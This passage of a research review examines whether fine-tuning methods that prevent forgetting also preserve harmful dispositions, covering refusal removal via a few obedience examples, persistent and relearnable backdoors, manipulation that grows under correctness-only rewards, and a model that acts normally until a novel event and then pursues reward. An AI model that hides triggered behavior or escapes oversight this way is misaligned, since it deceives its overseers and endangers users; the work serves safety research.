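If fine-tuning mostly suppresses the abilities it stops using, it may also mostly suppress the tendencies that developers want to remove. Refusal, a disposition, behaves this way. Zheng and colleagues started with Llama 2 7B Chat, which refused every harmful request in their test. Fine-tuning on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent cut its refusals to zero, and fine-tuning on ten examples of refusals brought them back to about 99 percent. In another study, training Llama 3.2 3B on a commonsense reasoning task lowered its refusal rate from 88 to 75.5 percent. Abro and Tahir's filter, designed to restore abilities, also raised the refusal rate to 84 percent.

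But refusal is a habit that developers add after pretraining, so these results don't show that pretrained dispositions survive. And ten examples might teach a model to refuse even if it had kept nothing of the earlier habit.

An experiment by Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, makes that second objection serious. They trained chess models on whole games but never trained them to predict the reply when a king was in check. Once this training began, the models learned to escape check with less than 1 percent of the data that a new model needed, or 3 to 7.5 percent counting a short restart phase. Training on the rest of the games had made the skill easy to acquire. The models had not forgotten it, because they had never trained on it directly. An equally difficult rule with scrambled moves took 2.4 to 16 times as much data.

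When a harmful tendency returns after a few examples, the model's other knowledge could likewise have made it easy to relearn. The danger to users is the same, but in that case there may be no stored tendency for a developer to erase.

The grammar experiment is only indirect evidence about dispositions, because the grammar contains nothing like flattery or hostility. The network kept the ability to interpret deleted rules, which is different from an inclination to write them. When Luo and colleagues gave the fine-tuned network the first half of a sequence, written partly in deleted rules, it still wrote the second half almost entirely in kept ones. By analogy, a model that no longer flatters people may still recognize flattery well without being inclined toward it.

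Such recognition could last longer in an assistant than in the network trained on the grammar. An assistant's fine-tuning data still includes rude, mistaken and manipulative users, while the deleted rules no longer appeared in any of the network's input.

Developers also train against bad behavior directly, using DPO and RL, rather than only leaving it out of the data. Luo and colleagues studied only SFT. Their results with an altered loss suggest that pressure on outputs does not by itself erode representations, but penalizing a behavior may change weights that leaving it out of the data would not.

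Enough training on other material can remove nearly everything a model learned earlier. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them entirely to another. Traces of the first language remained mainly in the lowest layers, and the models relearned it only 14 percent faster than models that had never been trained on it. However, the models received far more training on the second language than on the first, whereas an assistant's fine-tuning is usually much shorter than its pretraining.

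Backdoors are dispositions that researchers can implant and then track, and results with them vary. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a second backdoor into models that already had one, and the first stopped working in about 56 percent of 115 experiments.

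## How anti-forgetting methods work

Developers try to keep a model's old abilities usable when they fine-tune it, because an ability that remains in the model but never shows up in its answers is no use to the person asking. Different methods hold fixed the weights, the outputs, part of the training data, or the number of weights that can change. Nobody designed these methods to distinguish capabilities from dispositions. What each method protects depends on what it takes from the old model.

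### Holding the weights

The simplest method, used in the grammar experiment, is a penalty that pulls every weight equally back toward its old value. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) tested it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits whose pixels they had shuffled in a fixed order, then trained it on digits shuffled in other orders. Without a penalty, the network forgot the earlier versions. With the equal penalty, it forgot much less but could not learn the new versions properly.

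Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), pulls hardest on the weights that matter most to the old task. For an old task A and a new task B, training minimizes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²,

where L_B is the loss on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θ*ᵢ is its value after task A, and λ sets the overall strength. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information. To estimate it, one measures how fast the log-probability of the model's output changes as the weight changes, squares this rate, and averages over inputs from task A. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 costs 0.05 if its Fisher information is 10, but only 0.0005 if it is 0.1. The digit network could now learn new versions and keep the old ones. A game-playing network learned several Atari games in turn, whereas ordinary training never got it past one.

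The Fisher information also relates changes in weights to changes in outputs. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that, for small changes, the sum of ½Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)² approximates the KL divergence between the old and new models on the old task's prompts. EWC can therefore substitute for comparing their outputs directly, and it takes less computation. The penalty depends on the data the developer uses to estimate F. If those data include flattering replies, it will also protect the weights that produce flattery.

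### Holding the outputs

A KL anchor lets the weights move freely as long as the outputs stay similar. In RL, training then maximizes

average reward − β · KL(new model ‖ reference model),

where β sets the price of drifting. Developers adopted the anchor mainly to keep RL stable and to stop models from exploiting flaws in the reward.

One weakness of the penalty as a guard against forgetting is that training computes it on the new task's prompts, while forgetting is a change in behavior on other prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues prove that the expected reward on an old task can change by at most B√(HD/2), where B is the range of possible rewards, H the maximum answer length in tokens, and D the average divergence per token on the *old* task's prompts. Divergence on the new task's prompts gives no such bound unless the two tasks are similar.

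They tested this by training Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text, on five tasks in succession. They used GRPO, an RL method that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. The 4-billion-parameter model finished with an average accuracy of 52.2 percent with the anchor and 48.5 percent without it. But the anchor gave no consistent gain across model sizes, and the anchored models learned each new task slightly less well. A method derived from EWC penalized changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks. With it, the 4-billion-parameter model finished at 67.3 percent, compared with 55.9 percent for the best competing RL method.

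### Holding the data

Replay mixes old training examples into the new training. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered it impractical for long series of tasks because the amount of stored data grows with each task, but a company that pretrained a model usually still has the text. OpenAI used replay for InstructGPT, its 2022 predecessor to ChatGPT. RL from human feedback had lowered the model's scores on standard language tests, so the developers mixed pretraining text into the RL updates. Pretraining text contains flattery and hostility as well as facts, so replay trains the model on all of them again.

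Replay can also be selective. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) studied models that forget during RL even though the set of training problems never changes. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its answers are right or all are wrong, so the problems it learns from keep changing, and it can lose solutions it had already found. The researchers stored correct answers and kept training on them, which reduced forgetting in seven of eight combinations of model and task. For Qwen3-8B-Base on competition mathematics, the average gap between a problem's best earlier success rate and its final one fell from 17.5 to 4.5 percentage points.

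Replay also beat a KL anchor on mathematics. An anchor to the base model can't preserve solutions the model discovered later, and it pulls the model toward the base model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Replaying only verified successes avoids both problems, though a correct answer can still have an unwanted tone or reflect an unwanted habit.

### Limiting what can change

Freezing keeps the weights in chosen layers fixed during fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes all the original weights. For each weight matrix W that it adapts, it trains only an adapter, made of two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product BA to W. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 131,072 weights, about 0.8 percent of the matrix's 16.8 million. Removing the adapter restores the base model exactly.

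But the model can still forget with the adapter in place. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), models fine-tuned on programming instructions scored 0.509 on earlier abilities with LoRA and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. When the models were fine-tuned on mathematics instead, the scores were almost the same, 0.567 and 0.559. The protection may also come from learning less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small language model, on a series of tasks. LoRA cut average forgetting from 19.9 to 0.6 percent, but its final accuracy was 59.5 percent, compared with 64.5 for full fine-tuning.

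LoRA limits the number of trainable weights but doesn't specify which behavior to keep, so developers can combine it with a method that does. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), adding an EWC-like penalty to LoRA raised accuracy on earlier material from 60.9 to 65.9 percent.

### RL's Razor

The choice between SFT and RL can matter as much as any of these safeguards. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. For SFT in mathematics and chemistry, they used correct answers written by DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare forgetting at equal performance on the new task.

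Six benchmarks measured forgetting: HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), MMLU (knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), IFEval (following instructions) and HumanEval (programming). The RL models' earlier abilities barely changed as they improved on the new task, whereas SFT models improved at the expense of those abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models on the new task's prompts. In the language model results, a quadratic fit on this divergence explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting. To test the relationship more thoroughly, Shenfeld and colleagues pretrained a small network on images of clothing and digits, then fine-tuned it only on the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so the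 network could reach perfect accuracy in many ways.

Here R² reached 0.96, and SFT and RL runs fell on the same curve. Other predictors did worse, with R² reaching at most 0.55 for changes in activations and 0.58 for changes in weights scaled by their Fisher information, as in EWC. EWC may still be useful, because a penalty can reduce forgetting even if its size doesn't predict forgetting across different training methods.

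Shenfeld and colleagues also used the toy setup to test whether RL itself was responsible for the reduced forgetting. Suppose the pretrained network, shown an even digit, gives each of the five even answers a probability of 18 percent and each odd answer 2 percent. An SFT dataset that labels every even image "0" pushes nearly all the probability onto one answer, a divergence from the base of ln(1/0.18) ≈ 1.71. If the network instead keeps its relative preferences among the correct answers, each even digit gets 20 percent, and the divergence is only ln(0.20/0.18) ≈ 0.11. When the researchers trained the network with ordinary SFT on labels drawn from this closest correct distribution, which they call the oracle, it forgot even less than with RL.

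The oracle run changed the labels but kept the SFT algorithm, so it separates the effect of the learned distribution from the effect of the training method. RL tends to find a nearby solution because it trains on-policy, meaning on answers that the current model produces. It raises the probability of the correct answers, and it rewards "0" and "4" equally. The researchers prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest correct solution, under assumptions that neural networks don't generally satisfy.

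*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reaches a similar explanation by analyzing a simple linear classifier. Even when every example is correct, SFT also trains the model to match the examples' arbitrary choices among correct answers, and this can disturb what the model learned before.

### Retaining by Doing

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for RL in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The gain is the improvement on the training task, and the drop is the average loss on other tasks, both in percentage points. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle.

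| Trained on | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Chen and colleagues explain this by the shape of the model's distribution. SFT minimizes KL(target ‖ model), which heavily penalizes the model for giving low probability to any target answer. RL with an anchor minimizes KL(model ‖ target), which penalizes the model for giving answers that are unlikely under the target. One would expect RL to forget more, since the model can concentrate on one group of good answers and drop the rest.

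In a simulation with a single bell curve as the model, RL forgot slightly more than SFT. By the time each method had learned the new task, RL had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old knowledge and SFT had lost 0.64. But a language model's distribution probably has many peaks. When the simulated model had separate peaks for old and new behavior, RL moved the new peak into place and left the old one nearly unchanged, while SFT drew probability away from the old peak and lost 0.12 of the overlap. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically, showing that RL's disturbance of the old peak is exponentially small if the peaks are far enough apart. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, however, RL began to forget when the new peak had farther to travel.

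The two accounts agree that RL forgets less mainly because it uses on-policy data. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether learning from wrong answers reduces forgetting, but an RL method that learns only from correct answers retained old abilities about as well as GRPO. Chen and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty was responsible. When they removed it from GRPO, they saw a similar balance of gains and drops, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval.

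They disagree about how much the divergence explains. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, it correlated with forgetting at only 0.52. When they trained Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU, SFT on another model's answers produced a larger divergence than SFT on the model's own earlier answers (48.4 against 39.3) but a smaller drop (28.9 points against 34.6). The overall correlation may understate the relationship because it pools tasks whose divergences differ greatly in scale. Divergences on Countdown reached the hundreds for SFT, while those on IFEval stayed below 62.

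Training on the model's own earlier answers also complicates the oracle result. Chen and colleagues generated answers with the initial model and kept the correct ones, which is nearly the oracle's method. The model still drifted far and forgot much of what it knew. Labels close to the base model's distribution are therefore not enough to keep a language model close to its starting point, perhaps because repeated training on a fixed sample overfits it. When the researchers generated new answers at the start of each epoch (a pass through the training prompts), SFT caused little or no forgetting.

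### Whether an explicit penalty helps

If divergence predicts forgetting, penalizing divergence should reduce forgetting. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested this in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, using model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to favor rheumatoid arthritis as a diagnosis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients or low doses for Asian patients. Models trained with DPO kept more of their general medical accuracy than those trained with SFT. DPO implicitly penalizes KL divergence from a reference model, so the researchers added an explicit KL penalty to SFT to see whether it would close the gap.

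The penalty didn't measurably improve retention of medical accuracy. Retention, measured as a share of the base model's accuracy, changed by +1.5, +0.2 and −0.9 percentage points for the age, race and gender biases, while DPO's advantage over plain SFT was 9 to 12 points. The evidence is weak because the researchers tried only one penalty strength, and only one to three training configurations per bias and SFT method installed the flaw well enough to count. The experiment also provides little evidence about a KL penalty in RL.

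Together with the RL results, it suggests that low divergence can indicate good retention even if penalizing divergence is not a good way to achieve it. The anchor restrains both harmless and harmful changes on the new prompts, and may miss changes elsewhere.

### What the retention scores leave out

The same model organisms show that capability scores reveal little about dispositions. The original Llama model chose the arthritis answer for 4.4 percent of the test cases about women. The DPO models that passed the researchers' threshold chose it at least 75 percent of the time, yet kept 98 percent of the original's MMLU score and nearly all of its conversational quality.

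Most of the benchmarks in *RL's Razor* likewise measure whether a model can answer correctly. TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring a disposition, because a model can score badly by repeating popular errors, but the paper plots only one overall measure of earlier performance when it compares SFT with RL. Chen and colleagues averaged two tests of safety behavior with tests of mathematics and general knowledge, so losing refusals lowers the average just as losing arithmetic does. Neither study measured whether sycophancy or social biases survived.

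RL may well preserve such tendencies. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new tasks. They scored each model's similarity to the base model, with 1 meaning that the paragraphs had the same relationships to one another in both. The RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, so RL evidently preserved much more than the benchmarks tested.

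Where researchers have measured a disposition separately, it has followed the same pattern as capabilities. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned assistants on grade-school mathematics with many settings. The further a model's outputs moved from what they were before this training, the lower it scored on safety and helpfulness, although larger models lost less. Earlier fine-tuning had instilled these dispositions, and developers wanted to keep them.

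## Whether anti-forgetting methods protect harmful behavior

If a model loses good dispositions as it drifts from the reference model, a method that keeps it close to the reference may also preserve bad ones. For the KL anchor, a short calculation shows exactly what an ideally trained model would keep.

### The best possible anchored model

For a single prompt, let r(y) be the reward for answer y, π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model, and π(y) its probability under the new model. Anchored RL maximizes

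Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The probabilities must sum to 1, so at the maximum the derivative with respect to every π(y) equals the same constant, c:

r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β = c.

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The objective is concave, so there is no other maximum.

Dividing this formula for one answer by the formula for another gives the odds between them. If the two rewards are equal, the exponentials cancel and the odds equal the reference model's for any β. Because the exponential is never zero, penalizing an answer that the reference model sometimes gives makes it rarer but never eliminates it.

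Suppose the reference model gives a correct and frank answer with probability 0.30, a correct but manipulative answer with probability 0.20, and a wrong answer with probability 0.50. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the probability of each correct answer by e² ≈ 7.39, which gives 2.22, 1.48 and 0.50. Dividing each by their sum gives the new probabilities, 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. The model is now more accurate, but it manipulates 35 percent of the time instead of 20 percent.

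| Answer | Reference | Correctness rewarded | Manipulation earns 0 | Grader misses half of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and frank | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Correct and manipulative | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Wrong | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Giving manipulative answers a reward of 0 cuts them to 7 percent, and a reward of −1 would cut them to 1 percent. In the last column, the grader detects only half of the manipulative answers and gives the other half full reward. With this grader, 24 percent of answers are manipulative after training, more than before, and nearly nine tenths of those are the kind the grader misses.

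Manipulation rises when training rewards only correctness because, in this example, only correct answers are manipulative. If 40 percent of the wrong answers were manipulative too, the overall rate would stay at 40 percent. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that, in general, each training step changes the average level of a trait by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the step multiplies each answer's probability. Biologists use this formula, the Price equation, to describe how traits spread under natural selection. Soubki and colleagues tested it by training a small Qwen model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, rewarding only correctness. The equation closely accounted for the changes in how often a wrong suggestion swayed the model.

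Changing how a developer counts successes doesn't necessarily help. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training that rewards a model for solving a problem at least once in several tries. With right-or-wrong rewards, the best model has the same form as before, but with a larger effective β on problems it already solves often. Frank and manipulative solutions would therefore keep their original odds relative to each other.

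*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that the reference model in RL from human feedback is often the model after SFT, not the base model. Anchoring to that model protects habits that SFT introduced, such as the sycophancy that appeared in OLMo-2 at that stage, along with any improvements SFT made.

However, the anchor still allows a model to drop a behavior. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of unstable RL training, explains that the usual KL penalty penalizes a model for giving answers that are unlikely under the reference model, but not for failing to give likely ones. Suppose the model in the example gave frank answers 88 percent of the time and never gave manipulative ones. It would earn the same reward as the model trained on correctness alone, and its KL penalty would be only about 0.22 higher. Rewarding correctness alone does nothing to offset that extra penalty, but a reward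 that also counts against manipulation does.

### Equally rewarded answers in trained networks

The formula describes the best possible model, which training may not reach. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li and colleagues tested whether training reaches it, using sequences from hidden Markov models. These are random processes whose hidden state changes from step to step and produces a visible symbol each time. The hidden state had two parts, a task variable and a nuisance variable. Small networks pretrained on the sequences learned to represent how likely each hidden state was, given the symbols so far.

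In post-training, a network had to choose a symbol at certain points. Each class contained two symbols, and choosing either one earned a reward if the class matched the task variable. The nuisance variable did not affect the reward, but it did affect which of the two symbols the pretrained network preferred. The two symbols therefore resemble the frank and manipulative answers in the example.

Li and colleagues used a linear probe to measure how much of the nuisance information the network still represented. To see whether the network used it, they replaced a sequence with one that had the same task symbols but different nuisance symbols, and measured how much the network's choice probabilities changed. They also calculated what share of the variance in the activations the information accounted for. In the table, 1.00 means no change from the base model, and "represented" refers to the part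 of the information that helps predict the next symbol.

| Post-training | Represented | Used | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL with a strong anchor (β = 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| RL without an anchor | 0.97 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
| SFT | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Anchored RL and SFT earned almost the same reward, 0.691 and 0.693, but SFT had rerouted the nuisance information. This happened because whoever wrote the training examples knew the right class and ignored the nuisance variable when choosing between the two symbols. SFT replaces the old model's preferences among correct answers with those of the data's writer. A developer can use this to remove a habit, but careless data could just as well introduce one.

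With weaker anchors, down to β = 0.04, the networks still reproduced the reference model's odds almost exactly. With GRPO, they stopped preserving the preferences somewhere between 0.02 and 0.003. Li and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's published recipes used 0.04 in 2024 and 0.001 in 2025, on either side of this threshold, and that most current recipes use no anchor at all. The threshold may differ in large models.

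None of this erased the information, so Li and colleagues tried strong weight decay for 50,000 steps, ten times the usual length of training. Under SFT, the part of the nuisance information that doesn't help predict the next symbol fell to 69 percent of its original level after 10,000 steps, 30 percent after 30,000 and 0.1 percent after 50,000. An anchored network with the same weight decay kept 64 percent of that part and nearly all of the part that does help. These long runs, which used a single random seed, suggest that fine-tuning is unlikely to erase information that a model needs for prediction, such as what a user believes, even if it stops the model from flattering the user.

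Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with two Qwen3 base models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models read a long stream of letters from a similar process and received a reward for choosing a letter from the right class. With an anchor, their preferences between equally good letters grew stronger and then returned to the base model's. This took up to 1,000 steps at β = 0.3 or above and 4,000 to 10,000 steps at β = 0.04, so a shorter run with a weak anchor would have ended with exaggerated preferences.

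Without an anchor, the preferences became ten to twenty times stronger, measured in log-odds. A tenfold increase would turn a 60–40 preference into roughly 98–2. In the main experiments with small networks, by contrast, the preferences strengthened only briefly before the network settled on one symbol in each class regardless of the nuisance variable. Leaving out the anchor therefore does not reliably remove an unrewarded habit, and may strengthen it. But preferences between letters are far simpler than dispositions, and nobody has measured the size of this effect in RL on ordinary tasks.

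These results can be reconciled with *RL's Razor*, which found that RL stays near the base model even without an anchor, because that finding was mainly a comparison with SFT. In the small networks, too, unanchored RL preserved more of the original preferences than SFT did, though less than anchored RL. A model's overall distance from the reference also doesn't determine its preferences among correct answers. When Li and colleagues compared runs with the same KL divergence, 0.38, the unanchored ones had already lost more of the original preference than any anchored one.

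Li and colleagues' analysis also gives one reason why the proof in *RL's Razor* that RL finds the closest correct solution may not apply to real networks. A network uses the same weights for all inputs, so an update that favors one symbol in one context also favors it in others, and a small initial imbalance can grow until the network always outputs that symbol.

### Replay, freezing and backdoors

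Backdoors allow a more direct test of other anti-forgetting methods, because researchers know which harmful behavior to look for. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that classified film reviews as positive or negative but declined to answer when a trigger was present. They fine-tuned it on mathematics and programming in three ways: with an ordinary update of all the weights, with added replay of film reviews without the trigger, and with part of the network frozen. The table shows how often the trigger still worked and the model's accuracy on each task, in percent.

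| Fine-tuning | Backdoor success | Film reviews | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67 | 80.8 | 46.0 | 45.8 |
| With clean replay | 100 | 87.8 | 41.0 | 46.2 |
| With freezing | 100 | 95.0 | 58.2 | 9.8 |

Replay and freezing both preserved the old skill better than the ordinary update did, and both kept the backdoor fully working. The replay result is more striking because the replayed reviews were harmless, so practicing the skill was enough to preserve the hidden behavior attached to it. Freezing also kept the model from learning much programming.

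This backdoor was designed to survive further training. Two simpler backdoors in the same model had success rates of 0 and 17 percent after training with replay, although an earlier round of training on clean reviews had already removed most of their effect. Replay therefore doesn't preserve every backdoor connected with the replayed skill.

An implanted trigger also differs from a disposition that a model picked up in pretraining. An attacker teaches a model one response to one trigger, whereas flattery appears throughout web text and in many kinds of conversation. Flattery could therefore be harder to remove, because it is connected to more of what the model learned, or easier, because ordinary fine-tuning offers many occasions to correct it. Cui and colleagues' comparison shows only that a method for protecting a capability can also protect hidden behavior.

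### Moving away from the old weights

If staying close to the old weights helps a backdoor survive, moving away from them may help remove it. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024) tested this on image classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning on a small set of clean images lowered the backdoors' average success rate from 96.9 to 38.9 percent, but some backdoors hardly changed. Continuing past the fine-tuned weights in the same direction made the backdoors much weaker and left performance on clean images about the same. Ordinary fine-tuning had stopped too early, at weights that worked well for both clean images and triggered ones.

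The method pushes the weights of the final layers as far as possible from where they started, and adds a penalty if the error on clean images exceeds a limit. One backdoor still worked 96.1 percent of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 0.2 percent of the time after this method. Accuracy on clean images was 92.8 and 92.3 percent, respectively. The method doesn't require knowing the trigger. Like replay, it uses clean examples to preserve the capability, but it also forces the weights to move.

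Making the method protect accuracy more strongly can also preserve more of the backdoor. Across three backdoors, quadrupling the penalty for errors on clean images raised average accuracy from 92.1 to 92.5 percent, but also raised the backdoors' average success rate from 0.3 to 9.4 percent.

No comparable experiment has pushed a language model's weights away from their starting point, but other kinds of training have disabled backdoors in language models. Huang and colleagues trained a second backdoor into models that already had one, then trained the models to behave normally when the second trigger appeared. Although this last step never used the first backdoor's trigger, the first backdoor's success rate fell below 5 percent in 35 of 40 runs. In one model they examined more closely, intermediate layers still showed signs of detecting the original trigger, so the training had suppressed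 the behavior without fully erasing the mechanism behind it.

Such removal doesn't have to damage capabilities. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) tested language models on common-sense, science and general-knowledge questions before and after removing backdoors. Scores fell somewhat compared with the original model, but they fell just as much in control models, so the additional training caused the drop rather than the removal.

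Defenses against backdoors may not remove them completely. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a relearning test on models that several leading defenses had cleaned. A few rounds of training on data with a small number of poisoned examples brought most of the backdoors back to success rates above 80 percent. Models that had never had a backdoor resisted the same training, so the cleaned models had probably kept something of the backdoor rather than learning it anew.

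Zhu and colleagues propose deliberately using catastrophic forgetting to remove backdoors. They argue that training can remove a backdoor and spare the model's abilities only if it overlaps with what the model learned for the backdoor and is independent of what it learned for its legitimate task. This is harder when the backdoor and the task rely on the same features.

### Anchoring to an aligned model

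An anchor can also make fine-tuning safer if the reference model already behaves well. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026, *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, then asked it general questions unrelated to the training data. One version added a KL penalty for moving away from the original assistant. Another mixed in 5 percent of examples from an ordinary instruction dataset, chosen because deliberately misaligned models assigned their answers much lower probability than an aligned model did. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, which was 0.1 percent for the original assistant.

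| Harmful training data | No defense | KL anchor | Selected good examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The anchor reduced emergent misalignment by about 90%. It works the same way as an anchor that preserves manipulation, except that this reference model rarely gives harmful answers. Kaczér and colleagues cite an earlier finding that broad misalignment appears after a little more training without the anchor, so the model doesn't become permanently resistant.

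The anchor also interfered with learning. To measure this, the researchers invented algebra problems in which familiar operators had new meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. After ordinary SFT, the model solved 30 to 38 percent of them. With the anchor, it solved between 0 and 1 percent, no more than the untrained model.

The anchor did less harm on more realistic tasks. On questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the anchored model scored 44.6 percent, slightly better than the ordinary model's 41.6. In a separate experiment with RL on grade-school mathematics, the anchor lowered accuracy from 90.7 to 87.7 percent.

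The selected examples reduced misalignment at least as much as the anchor did, and the model could still learn the redefined operators. It gave incoherent answers more often than the anchored model, but less often than a model trained with no defense. With this method, the developer uses examples of good behavior to specify what to preserve, instead of preserving everything the old model does.

Another method meant to prevent forgetting did almost nothing to preserve a model's earlier disposition. It penalizes changes in the model's activations, and other researchers had developed it to keep fine-tuned models from losing concepts. When a model was trained on legal advice with this penalty, 26.8 percent of its answers were misaligned, slightly more than with no defense. The penalty may have been too weak, since it didn't hinder learning either.

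Kaczér and colleagues also tried pushing the model's activations toward an "evil" direction during fine-tuning, so that training would shift the weights less in that direction. This cut misalignment by 96.6 percent on average and did not impair SFT on harmless tasks. But in the RL experiment, pushing equally hard reduced accuracy in mathematics to 38.3 percent, below the 66.3 percent the model scored before any fine-tuning. Most of the SFT figures come from single training runs.

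### Harmful behavior close to a harmless model

So far, an anchor has preserved whatever the reference model tends to do. But *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model anchored to a harmless reference can still be harmful when the reference is a base model that predicts what trustworthy people would do.

A predictor can't be certain what people will never do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. Suppose a base model matches people's behavior except that it gives a probability of 0.001 to an action they never take. It is still an excellent imitation, since KL(people ‖ base) is only about 0.001. A new model identical to the base model has zero divergence from it, but KL(new ‖ people) is infinite because the new model sometimes takes that action.

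RL can turn such a small probability into a large one. If the base model gives a whole course of behavior probability p, a model that always behaves that way and otherwise acts like the base model has a total divergence from it of ln(1/p), which is 10 for p = 1/22,026. In the formula for the best anchored model, with β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of a behavior by e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026. Behavior that the base model shows in about one in 22,000 conversations would then appear in about half of them.

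Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an ideal predictor that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about people's behavior, with more weight on those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis that has predicted well so far, there is another that makes exactly the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts that people will do whatever earns the most reward. Past observations fit both equally well, so if the program for the second is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. A model can therefore behave normally until the event and then pursue reward without restraint, with a one-time increase in divergence of at most about Δ bits.

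More data hardly helps the predictor. It rules out events that have occurred by showing what people did at the time, but there are always simple events that have not yet happened. The complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly over time than any computable function that increases without limit.

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral 8x7B, a base model, to simulate a student, and trained a second model to play the teacher. The teacher earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Its total divergence from Mixtral over a conversation could not exceed 10 in some runs and 20 in others. With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and a sentiment classifier scored its empty replies as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence occurred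 in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral would also have been likely to continue the conversation with silence, so staying silent added little divergence. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's teaching better than this teacher's in 88.7 percent of transcript comparisons.

Longer conversations did not reduce the problem, although they spread the same total divergence over more tokens. With a limit of 20, empty replies made up an even larger share of the teacher's turns. The average divergence per token can therefore be small even when a model no longer behaves normally.

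The theorem concerns a predictor that nobody can build, and it proves that a harmful model exists near the base model, not that training will find it. The silent teacher was unhelpful rather than dangerous. Mixtral gave silence a very low probability and the reward made it common, so the anchor was not preserving an existing habit. A KL anchor does rule out anything to which the reference model gives zero probability, and Cohen and colleagues show that limiting a simpler measure, the total difference in probabilities, would be less safe. They propose a more cautious reference, though no one has found a practical way to build it. It would give each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible hypothesis and request human help when too little probability remains.

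### When a method has to protect harmful behavior

A method necessarily protects a harmful behavior only if it excludes every model that has the capability without the behavior. Keeping the old model exactly as it is would do that, but it amounts to not fine-tuning. A KL anchor necessarily protects the behavior only if the reference model shows it on the training prompts, the reward is the same for the behavior and its harmless alternatives, and training gets close to the best possible anchored model.

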